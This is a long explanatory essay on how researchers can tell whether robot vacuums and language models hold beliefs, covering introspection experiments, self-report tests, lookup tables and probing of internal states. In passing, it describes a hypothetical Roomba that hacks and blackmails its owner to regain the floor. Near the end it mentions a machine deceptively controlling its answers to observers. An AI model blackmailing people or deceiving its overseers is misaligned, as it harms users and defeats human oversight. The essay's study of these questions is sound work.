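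The model failed in the other 80% or so of trials. In one, with "ocean" injected, it answered that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey counts only the detection and the name as verified, because the model may have made up its descriptions of how the thought felt. He calls a report *grounded* if it causally depends on the state it describes. A model's statement that it is a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, is correct, but it isn't grounded if the model merely learned the sentence in training.

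*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. One with 27 billion parameters detected 10.8% of injections at a fairly low strength, with no false alarms. Suppressing the part of its activations associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. A small trained addition to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't used to train the addition. Before its training as an assistant, the same model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. How often a model reports a state therefore depends heavily on how its makers trained it to answer, and a "no" may only reflect that training. The study also found that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model can correctly answer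 "yes" and still name the wrong concept.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, changed a model's answers by swapping one concept for another. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern in its activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand texts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the swapped-in item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They acknowledge that some such effect was to be expected, because they had picked the patterns for their influence on words.

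They therefore also took concept patterns obtained in Lindsey's way and split each into two parts, one that could be built from the word patterns and the remainder. After they adjusted both parts to the same strength, swapping the first put the new item among the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. The first part typically made up just 6 to 7% of the variation in the concept pattern, so most of the model's representation of a concept hardly affects what it reports.

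A state can guide what a model does without being in the part it can report on. When the researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and asked for the next word, it supplied one in the right tense, but the word "past" was not among the active word patterns. It did appear there when they asked when the events took place. A vacuum steered by a trained network might use a record of the door to choose its route without that record reaching the part that answers questions.

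### Where the sentences come from

Most first-person statements by language models have never been put to such a test. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced many of them to particular training texts. She counted phrases in the material used to train two families of small, openly documented models. The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in one general collection of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in another. It occurs 2,664 times per billion in the curated dialogues that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

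She then questioned one of the resulting assistants. It answered no in 23 of 25 trials when she asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 trials. The answers depended so much on the request that they can't all be reports of the same state.

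Šekrst compares a machine's self-reports to a recording of someone saying that it is raining. However sincere the speaker was, the recording is no evidence about today's weather, because today's weather had no part in producing it. She would accept a self-report as evidence only if it stays the same when the question is reworded and its "I" refers to the machine itself. If training made that kind of answer the default, the answer must also change when someone alters an internal state without changing the question. Researchers must have identified that state independently of its tendency to produce such answers. A trained denial of consciousness fails this test just as a trained claim does. She accepts that Lindsey's experiment shows answers depending on an internal state in this way, though unreliably and in a narrow domain. Her own models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so her percentages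 may not carry over to larger assistants, but the comparison to a recording doesn't depend on size.

Rewording the question is a simple test. The owner can ask "Is the kitchen door open?" and then "The kitchen door is shut, isn't it?" If the vacuum reports that the door is open in one answer and shut in the other, while its log and floor plan stay the same, the wording caused the change. Consistent answers prove much less, since a fixed phrase or a lookup table could produce them too.

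Another approach is to compare a model's answers with its activations. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters about 50 general questions on sentience, roughly the capacity for conscious feeling. They also trained "truth classifiers" on the models' activations during questions with known answers. In some training runs, they instructed the models always to answer yes or always to answer no, so that the classifiers would learn to separate what a model treated as true from what it was about to output. The models said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful.

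This counts against the suspicion that a trained "no" hides an internal "yes", though such classifiers sometimes pick up on things that merely coincide with truth. Kaiser and Enderby discuss some contrary evidence from Berg and colleagues (2025), who found that suppressing features linked to deception and role play made a model more likely to claim consciousness. But even a perfect match between a denial and a classifier's result wouldn't show that the denial depends on whether the model is sentient, because the same training could have produced both. Similarly, the vacuum's log and floor plan can match because both come from one laser reading.

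### When an answer counts

The vacuum's answer about the kitchen door is evidence of what it has recorded if someone has shown that the state steering the wheels helps cause the answer, and that changing what this state records changes the answer to match. The vacuum from the hallway stores a probability of 0.10 that the door is shut. With the vacuum on its dock and the sensor input held fixed, an observer could change that number to 0.95 where the planner reads it and ask the question again. If the answer depends on the record in this way, it should change from "open" to "shut". Changing the record for the bathroom door should not affect the answer about the kitchen. This second check would catch a reporter that uses the state as a random seed, or one that answers "shut" after any disturbance.

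The status-code design would pass if the software computed the code from the planner each time. The language model with the log summary would fail, but its designers could fix this by generating the summary from the floor plan whenever someone asks. With the end-to-end network, the observer first has to find the numbers that record the door without relying on the network's answers.

So we can't rely on the vacuum's answers to first discover the record in its memory. Once someone has checked that the answers match the record, asking becomes useful because it is quicker than opening the memory. But a software update could stop the answers from matching, and a vacuum that answers accurately about doors might still make up a reason for skipping the kitchen.

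## What inputs and outputs alone can show

The vacuum's answers about the kitchen door count as evidence of belief only if they are connected to how it drives, so it makes sense to study the driving. *Input-output testing* means studying a machine only through what its sensors receive and what it does or says. An observer can control what the vacuum's sensors receive by shutting doors and moving it around, then watch where it goes and ignore what it says.

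### Four tests without words

The observer can shut the kitchen door while the vacuum is on its dock, carry it to another room mid-run, create a shortcut by opening a door that has always been shut, or lift it so that its wheels spin in the air. The results should differ between a reactive controller such as the 2002 Roomba, a mapping vacuum, and a *lookup table*, a program that stores sensor histories, each paired with a movement. The lookup table here contains only histories that an engineer copied from a mapping vacuum's past runs in the same home, always with the kitchen door open.

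| Test | Reactive controller | Mapping vacuum | Lookup table of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the kitchen door | Wanders until it bumps into the door, then turns | Heads for the kitchen, stops at the door, and later avoids that route | Heads for the kitchen, then has no entry for the readings it gets at the door |
| Carry it to another room | Carries on as before | Drives as if it were still in the old place, or searches for its position, then goes back to what it missed | Has no entry once the readings jump |
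| Open a shortcut | Goes through only by chance | Uses the shortcut once its sensor has detected the opening, even if it has never driven that way | Has no entry once it detects the opening |
| Lift it | Keeps its wheels turning, unless a switch detects the lift | The same, though its wheel counts now disagree with its laser | Has no entry, unless someone lifted it during a past run |

The shut door is the most useful test here if the observer compares two cases. In both, the door is now shut and the vacuum is back on its dock, where its sensors receive the same readings. The cases differ only in whether the vacuum found the door open or shut on its last run. If it sets out for the kitchen only when it last found the door open, its movements depend on something that has lasted since that run. The 2002 Roomba would move in the same way in both cases.

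A robot vacuum can navigate well without a map. Many docks send out an infrared beam, and a reactive vacuum can return by following it. An observer can test for this by covering the beam and checking whether the vacuum still returns directly.

Psychologists developed tests like these for animals. Around 1930, Edward Tolman gave rats three routes to food and then blocked a stretch that the short and middle routes shared. Rats that ran into the block on the short route tended to take the long one next, without trying the middle one. In the 1970s, Emil Menzel carried young chimpanzees around a field while someone hid food in 18 places. When he released them, they collected most of the food by a different route from the one he had carried them along.

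The tests can also show how much a vacuum must store. Suppose a home has ten doors and the observer sets each one open or shut before a run, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. If the vacuum's next trip differs for each arrangement even though its readings at the dock are always the same, it must have at least 1,024 internal states. That takes at least ten bits of memory, which may be on the maker's server instead of in the machine.

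This inference needs no assumptions about the program, but it doesn't show what the memory is about. With a single door, for example, the vacuum might have stored only the length of its last run, since runs are shorter when it can't get into the kitchen. The observer could check this by switching the vacuum off early on a day when the door is open.

### A vacuum with its wheels in the air

Spinning wheels don't show that a Roomba lifted off the ground thinks it is cleaning, because a machine that merely sends power to its motors would do the same. The lifting test came up in an online argument about whether simple machines have values. One commenter suggested that amoebas and Roombas have minds without a clear distinction between beliefs and values, and said that a lifted Roomba would happily sit there thinking it was cleaning a nonexistent room.

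Another commenter imagined a better Roomba with a sensor that measures the force on its wheels. If lifted off the floor, it would detect no force and stop. The commenter didn't think this implied beliefs or desires. That seems right, since a reactive controller needs only one extra rule to stop this way. Real Roombas already have something similar, switches that detect when a wheel drops.

A third machine in the argument considers whether someone has lifted it, even though its wheels seem to be driving it along, and checks with an inertial sensor. Its inventor also imagined it breaking into the owner's computer and blackmailing the owner into putting it back on the floor. The proposed measure was how much the final state of the floor depends on which trick someone plays on the machine. An ordinary Roomba fails whenever its designers didn't foresee the trick, while this machine works out what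 has changed and still cleans the floor.

Having beliefs and values is probably a matter of degree, since we can imagine a continuous series of ever-better Roombas. This fits Dennett's view, but an observer can still find out roughly where a machine falls in the series. A vacuum that relies on a single switch to detect being lifted should fail when someone tapes over the switch. One that works out its location might still detect the lift because its laser readings stay the same while its wheels turn. Designers could add a rule for that too, so the observer should try combinations of evidence that the designers are unlikely to have planned for.

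The same argument included the case of a person who accepts a job finding misprints in an encyclopaedia from an employer who has used a false name, never reads the worker's emails and will never pay. The work is as futile as the Roomba's, but nobody doubts that the worker has beliefs, so being fooled is no evidence against having them. The response to evidence of the trick is what matters, and the worker would investigate and probably stop.

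### What outside experiments cannot settle

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine with a finite number of states by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. The results of any finite series of tests fit more than one machine. For example, a vacuum might contain a counter that makes it ignore the kitchen from its thousandth run on, and nobody would discover this from the inputs and outputs of its first 999 runs.

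Some internal differences never affect a robot's behavior. One program could keep an occupancy grid, while another kept only its raw sensor readings and rebuilt the same grid from them before every movement. If both were fast enough, they would always drive identically, so input-output testing can't reveal which one stores the grid between movements.

Moore also proved that a machine can have states that are all distinguishable in pairs, even though no experiment can determine which one it started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Suppose a machine with two buttons, A and B, may have started in state 1, 2 or 3. The experimenter has to press A first to distinguish 1 from 2, but A sends 1 and 3 to the same state, so later presses can't distinguish those two. Distinguishing 1 from 3 requires pressing B first, which sends 1 and 2 to the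 same state.

Testing a vacuum can change the record being tested. If an observer sends the vacuum to the kitchen to find out what it has recorded about the door, the vacuum takes a new reading there and updates the record. With two identical vacuums that have identical histories, the observer could run two different tests on the same state. Saving one vacuum's memory and restoring it after the first test would also work, but that requires access to more than inputs and outputs.

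If the observer knows that a machine has n states, n − 1 inputs are always enough to distinguish any two states that some experiment can distinguish. This doesn't help much in practice, because even the 256 bytes of working memory in the early Roomba design allow 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶, states.

### A list of every possible history

Two machines that behave alike might differ in whether they have a mind. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Two systems could behave the same way in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent.

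Block's example is a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, it finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would answer as an intelligent person would, but he thinks it has no intelligence. John McCarthy had mentioned such a table in passing in 1956.

In theory, an engineer could run a mapping vacuum's program on every possible series of sensor readings and store the resulting movements. Unlike a list of past runs, this list would be complete, so a machine that looked up its movements there would behave like the mapping vacuum in every test. But the list would have an entry for every possible next reading, and nothing in it would make one reading more expected than another. Under the definition used here, a belief has to set expectations, so this machine has no beliefs.

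The argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, and the machine is far from practical. Suppose the vacuum's only sensor is a bumper switch, which it reads ten times a second. A minute of driving then has 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible histories, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If each entry took one bit (turn or drive on), the 16 kilobytes of program storage in the early Roomba design could hold an entry for every history of 17 readings, which covers 1.7 seconds. A gigabyte would extend this to 3.3 seconds.

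A huge number of possibilities would remain even if we excluded most of these histories on the grounds that a bumper can't open and close ten times a second against a wall. If the switch closed at most once in each second, for a tenth of a second, there would be 11 possibilities per second and 11⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶², per minute.

No real vacuum works from a complete list of histories, and an incomplete list fails when the readings are new. A vacuum that does well in homes that neither it nor its makers have seen must therefore contain something more compact than a list. That could be a map, but it could also be a few rules that fit in very little memory, like those the 2002 Roomba used to cope with unfamiliar homes. To give evidence of a map, a vacuum has to show skills that depend on the past, such as going back to a room it missed, in a home where nobody could have prepared the answers.

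Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal processes. He compares it to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that someone else whispers to him. This reply seems less convincing for a vacuum, because the complete list produces the same movements as the mapping program by construction, and whoever wrote the list had finished before the observer arrived.

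### One behaviour, many goals

Even if the observer grants that the vacuum has beliefs and goals, its behaviour may not determine which ones. Suppose it drives up to the shut kitchen door. It may have recorded the door as open and be trying to clean the kitchen, or it may have recorded the door as shut and be trying to visit shut doors. The observer can test the second explanation by shutting the bathroom door in front of the vacuum, but if the vacuum ignores that door, its goal could still be to visit only shut kitchen doors.

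People face the same choice between beliefs and preferences when they explain each other's behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained the choices of an agent looking for somewhere to eat. Some suggested that it didn't know a doughnut shop was open, or wrongly believed a noodle shop was open. Others suggested that it preferred one doughnut shop to another.

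In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases, some of which come from false beliefs. They assume the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every situation and wants to find a planner and reward function that together produce this behaviour.

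For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit any behaviour without explaining it. In the first, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. In the second, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. In the third, the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is -1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. In an online argument about lifted Roombas, one commenter claimed that we can model a Roomba as maximising a utility function. Another replied that this is trivial because we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does, which is the second pair.

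Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these pairs, even if they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to specify it, and the empty pairs contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. A sensible pair also has an opposite of about the same complexity. For example, a vacuum that wants clean floors and plans well behaves just like one that wants dirty floors and plans as badly as possible. Part of the argument is informal, since the length of a program depends on the language, and they assume a "reasonable" one.

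They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation can't supply. This raises hard questions about what counts as a mistake in people, but it is less troubling for a vacuum, because its makers have published what it is for and we can assume that it is reasonably good at it. The observer should still state that assumption, because the machine's program might pursue something slightly different from what its designers intended.

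Some records don't show in behaviour for long periods. While the vacuum is cleaning the bedroom, its driving may not reveal what it has recorded about the kitchen door. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), researchers trained a network to predict what simulated agents would do, including agents that missed a change because it happened out of their view. The network learned that agents can act on false beliefs, but the researchers found it hard to extract beliefs that didn't immediately affect an agent's behaviour, so they also trained the network on the agents' reported beliefs. Doing the same with the vacuum would bring back the problem of checking its reports.

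### Recovering a model from choices

In some conditions, though, behaviour reveals a great deal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices. The observer sets the goals, which avoids the problem of unknown goals.

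They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent always perceives the full state, has at least two actions available, and makes the same choice whenever the history and goal are the same. It accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

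The observer recovers these probabilities by offering either-or goals. Suppose the kitchen doorway has a raised threshold, and the vacuum gets over it with probability 0.7 each time it tries. The observer gives it the goal of either crossing at most r times in 20 attempts or crossing more than r times. Its first move commits it to one option, say left for "at most r" and right for "more than r". An ideal vacuum picks whichever is more likely. When r is 13, the chance of at most r crossings is 0.39, so it turns right. When r is 14, the chance rises to 0.58, so it turns left. The observer can infer the probability of 0.7 from this switch at 14 out of 20, and needs to see only the first move for each goal.

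Real agents make mistakes, which blur the point where they switch. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that can handle 100 subgoals and 0.02 for one that can handle 1,000. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is only good at getting immediate results, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the assumptions, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

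A robot vacuum may fall outside this theorem. It accepts only a few goals, such as "clean the kitchen" or "return to the dock", and its owner can't ask it to cross a threshold at most 13 times. People also rearrange its environment. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent perceives everything, so a vacuum that met this assumption would never need to remember whether the kitchen door was open. The procedure recovers what the agent has learned about the effects of its actions, not a record of something out of sight.

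*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and don't perceive everything, provided δ is below one half. This seems to cover the vacuum on its dock, but the extended theorem still recovers only the effects of actions. The goals also refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best strategy is to choose the right first move and then wander at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent perceives, the agent could do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world.

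The theorem also can't be used to distinguish a map from a list, because it applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it works. A complete lookup table with entries for every goal would "contain" a world model, spread over its entries. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Another theorem is supposed to show that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, which would be true even of a regulator that responded in the same way to every state.

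They do offer a version closer to belief. If the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, true or false, the same procedure recovers that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) also assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives limits on how well anyone can predict its behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour. An observer who doubts that the vacuum has a model can't rely on that assumption.

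### If behaviour is what counts

Block's argument has force only if something besides behaviour matters. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that inner architecture doesn't matter. *Superficialism* is the view that having a belief depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe. On the version that counts only actual and potential behaviour, a creature of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who believes this. Such a creature is presumably impossible, but Schwitzgebel uses it to make a point about what "believe" means.

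His main argument is practical. We care what people believe because we care about what they would do, feel and infer. If two friends shared all of these tendencies but their minds worked differently inside, and we reserved "belief" for one of them, we would need another word for what they share, and that word would be more useful. He also objects to building the details of human minds into the definition of belief, since this would rule out aliens and AI systems before anyone examined them.

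Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the relevant facts, so he would count a machine without it as an in-between case at best. For robots he suggests the term "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. His example is a nurse's assistant robot that knows which drawer holds a patient's pills. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. At pill time it goes to the old drawer. A sophisticated robot would then ask whether somebody had moved the pills, search for them or call for help, rather than offer the patient an empty hand. It is natural to say that the robot believed the pills were still in the old drawer.

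The vacuum has far fewer of these tendencies. It goes to the shut door and may then try another way in, change its map or notify the owner that it couldn't reach the kitchen, but it won't wonder who shut the door. On Schwitzgebel's view, whether this is enough for belief* depends on whether the description is good enough for the purpose at hand, such as predicting where the vacuum will go next.

The two philosophers would disagree about a complete lookup table. One would say it had belief* if its behaviour matched that of a system with belief* in every circumstance, while Block would deny that it was intelligent. No robot vacuum is such a table, so testing one can't settle the disagreement. They could still agree on a good deal about real vacuums, because the first philosopher counts flexible behaviour in unfamiliar homes as part of having belief*, and Block counts it as evidence of the right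 kind of processing.

Superficialism attributes the belief to the whole machine, so it doesn't identify any number in memory as the belief. An owner who only wants to know where the vacuum will go doesn't need to find such a number, but someone who wants to correct the belief does. Even a strict superficialist has a reason to look inside, because potential behaviour includes everything the vacuum would do in homes and situations nobody has tried. Four tests in one home cover very little of that, and reading the vacuum's memory and program may be the quickest way to learn about the rest.

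## Reading the content of the internal state

An observer who reads a vacuum's memory has to work out what the stored numbers represent. This is fairly easy if engineers designed the memory as a floor plan. If the memory's format came from training, the numbers have no labels and the observer has to experiment to find out.

### Copying out a map

Engineers chose the format of a mapping vacuum's occupancy grid, so an observer can copy the grid, lay it over a measured floor plan and count the cells that agree. This count overstates the map's accuracy because many cells lie outside the home, where agreement is trivial. A stricter measure divides the number of cells that both the map and the floor plan mark as clear floor by the number that at least one marks as clear. If the home has 1,000 clear cells and the map shows 900, of which 800 are right, the overlap is 800 / (1,000 + 900 − 800), or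 73%.

The kitchen doorway is only 16 cells wide, so a map could be wrong about it and lose hardly any overlap. To check the doorway, the observer can run the vacuum past it at different times of day, with the door sometimes open and sometimes shut. If the values in those 16 cells change with the door and not with the daylight, they are about the door. When someone shuts the door while the vacuum is docked, the observer can read the old values and say exactly what they are wrong about.

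The observer would also need the program's code to confirm that the exported grid is the one the route planner uses, and not a copy for display in the app.

### Training and checking a probe

Suppose the vacuum runs on a trained network whose memory is a list of 300 numbers, fifty of which shift slightly with the position of the kitchen door. A probe can detect such a pattern.

To build one, the observer records the 300 numbers on many occasions, notes each time whether the vacuum last found the door open or shut, and trains the probe to predict the note from the numbers. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

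p(open) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₀₀h₃₀₀ + b)

Here the h's are the stored numbers, the w's and b are weights that training adjusts, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The probe receives no sensor readings, so anything it gets right must come from the internal state.

A linear probe with 300 weights can fit almost any 200 labels perfectly, even labels chosen by coin toss, so its score on the training examples is uninformative. The observer has to test it on new occasions, preferably in homes that neither the probe nor the network encountered in training. In a familiar home, the probe could succeed by identifying the home and giving the usual answer for that home, since some families always leave the kitchen door open.

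Even a good score in new homes needs a baseline. One control is to shuffle the door labels among the recorded states and train a new probe on them. Shuffling breaks any real connection between the states and the door, so the new probe's score must come from something else, such as how often the door is open. If the door is open 80% of the time, a probe that always predicts "open" scores 80%, and a real probe that scores 85% is only five points better.

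Another control is an untrained network with the same wiring but random weights, which receives the same sensor readings. Its memory also depends on the readings, so a probe may decode a lot from it. The difference between this probe's score and the score of the probe on the trained network is what training has added. The observer can also train a probe on the current sensor readings alone. If it does as well as the probe trained on the memory, the observer has no evidence that the memory adds anything.

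The size of the probe matters too. A large enough probe could learn to build a map itself from an hour of raw laser readings and use it to determine whether the door was open, even though the readings contain no map. A linear probe can compute very little on its own, which is the main reason to try one first.

### Agents that could not see

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, applied several of these checks to simulated robots, or agents. The agents had to reach a point such as "five metres north, two metres west" in digital copies of real houses. They sensed only their position and heading relative to the start, and had no camera, laser or bumper. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop, and it had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Each agent was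 a general-purpose network with a memory of 3,072 numbers and no component designed to hold a map. Training rewarded it for getting closer to the goal.

In houses that were new to them, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency (the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, averaged over all trips, with failures counting as zero) was 62.9%. A program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits had a path efficiency of only 46%, even with outside help that told it which way to turn at each wall.

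The test had to use new houses so that any information about the house in an agent's memory had to come from the current trip. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest routes there and reached every goal, but it reached none in a new house. Training had stored the first house in the network's weights.

The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision if they tried to move forward and their position didn't change as usual. A linear probe of their memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy on held-out data, and with 96% accuracy using only the ten most informative of the memory's 3,072 numbers. The baseline was the 50% expected from guessing. An untrained network would have been a harder baseline to beat, because its memory might also contain traces of the last action and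 the recent positions, which are among the inputs.

Wijmans and colleagues did use an untrained network as a control for floor plans. A larger decoding network took an agent's final memory and drew the clear floor within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. Training had added a good deal, but the map was still poor by the standards of a mapping vacuum. Some of it also came from the decoder, which had seen many houses in its own training. Where an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, although the agent had never touched it. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory is necessary for these drawings but not sufficient.

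Another decoder estimated where the agent had been earlier in the trip. For positions 100 steps back, its error was about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the researchers gave it memories from the wrong trips, a control much like scrambling the labels. The decoder was less accurate on detours, where an agent had gone out and looped back. The agents seem to have kept what was useful for reaching the goal and dropped the rest. If an observer can't decode the kitchen door from a vacuum's network, the reason may be that training never made the door useful to store.

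### Giving one agent's memory to another

The researchers also tested whether one agent could use another's memory. After an agent reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design and sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It did equally well on the return journey, so the memory was not just a list of moves to repeat.

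The successor left out detours and took shortcuts across floor that the first agent had never crossed. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the successor's path was an average of 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. The experiment copies Menzel's test with young chimpanzees.

The memory accounts for only part of the 22-point gain. Successors that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network taken along the same path, also did better than the first agent. Successors with the trained memory scored 13 points higher than either group. Part of the other nine points arises because the successors attempted only trips the first agent had completed, while the first agent's 62.9% includes zeros for its failures.

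The researchers trained the successor to use the memories it received, so it acted as a probe of what those memories contained. Its success shows that they contained enough about the house to plan a better route. It doesn't show that the first agent used this information. That agent might have steered by its last few collisions and ignored the rest of its memory.

A separate experiment on memory length tested the first agents themselves. At every step, the researchers rebuilt an agent's memory from only its most recent observations. With one observation, the agents almost never reached their destination. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This suggests that the agents' choices depended on information stored hundreds of steps earlier.

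However, no agent had trained with a memory that started blank in the middle of a trip, so some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar situation. New agents trained under a fixed memory limit did better than the original agents did when restricted to the same limit. Agents trained with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was practical, still did worse than agents with unlimited memory. So the agents probably used old information, but the experiment doesn't identify what it was, and it need not have been a map.

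### Agents that could see

The result for sighted agents may be more relevant to a vacuum with a laser, since it is not blind. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from agents with a depth camera and found no convincing evidence either way. When they measured how much the decoded plans overlapped with the real ones, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one, at 42.9% to 40.1%. The trained network scored higher, at 61.8% to 53.1%, on a measure that gives clear and blocked cells equal weight, so that a map showing everything as clear scores 50%. They couldn't use the transplant test because sighted agents already take nearly perfect routes, which leaves a successor little room to improve.

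They suspect that an agent that can see has less need to learn a map. It might store something sparser, such as which places connect to which, and get the details from its camera. A vacuum's network might similarly store little about walls that its laser will detect again. But the laser can't detect the kitchen door's position when the vacuum is on its dock, so a probe for that position could succeed even if a probe for the whole floor plan fails.

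Much recent work on robot control uses *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera pictures and a written instruction and produce movements, often of a robot arm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy, the part of a system that selects actions, can work without a separate planner or model of the world. *AWM-VLA* (2026) describes most vision-language-action models as reactive, because they choose the next few movements from the current picture with no explicit model of what will happen. The paper uses this description to motivate a new design and doesn't present it as a measured result, and a network could still contain a model that nobody built into it.

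*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained two probes on each of the 33 layers of OpenVLA, a model with about seven billion parameters. The labels for one probe covered 224 possible facts about objects, such as whether one is behind another or whether a container is open. The labels for the other covered 12 facts about what the robot arm was doing, such as whether it had grasped something.

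OpenVLA first turns the camera picture into a list of numbers. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes on the model's later activations to predict how these numbers would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps, in 400 recorded runs of robot-arm tasks. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average change and 1 is perfect. Depending on the set of tasks, the best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step and between 0.52 and 0.67 for thirty.

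Probes trained on the activations always did better than probes trained on the encoded image alone. The researchers scrambled the labels 100 times for each of 123 probes, and no probe trained on the scrambled labels could predict anything. An early version of OpenVLA showed little evidence of the same ability, so this seems to have developed with training.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal model of the world, but a more modest explanation also fits their results. The activations presumably contain the movement that the model is about to make, while the picture code doesn't. A probe could then learn how such movements usually change the picture and predict the change, even if OpenVLA had not computed it. The researchers also tested the probe on the latest recordings in their data, not on new surroundings, and they didn't alter any activations to see what effect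 that would have.

None of this would help with the kitchen door if the vacuum's internal state kept no record of it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines whether linear probes should work on such models, a question it describes as largely unexplored. In its simplified account, the internal representation depends only on the current observation and the instruction. If a vacuum worked like this, the same view and instruction on the dock would produce the same state whether it had last found the door open or shut. It might represent an open cupboard in front of its camera very well, but a probe could not find a record of the kitchen door. The blind agents had a memory that lasted through the trip, and a vacuum would need one that also lasts through its hours on the dock.

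### Why carrying information is not enough

If a probe does succeed, it shows that the state carries information about the door. The standard measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the door is open half the time, so that its position is worth one bit, and the vacuum's record matches the door on 90% of occasions. The uncertainty left after reading the record is

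−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A record that was wrong on 90% of occasions would also carry 0.53 bits, since anyone who knew this could reverse it.

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) contains some of the best objections to treating such information as knowledge. Flint imagines a robot vacuum that has unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. If he found out, he might switch it off. He would be less concerned if it had merely recorded some videos of people, even though the videos might contain all the data needed to build that understanding. He also wants to inspect the vacuum's internals directly, because a deceptive machine could control its answers and even the bets it makes.

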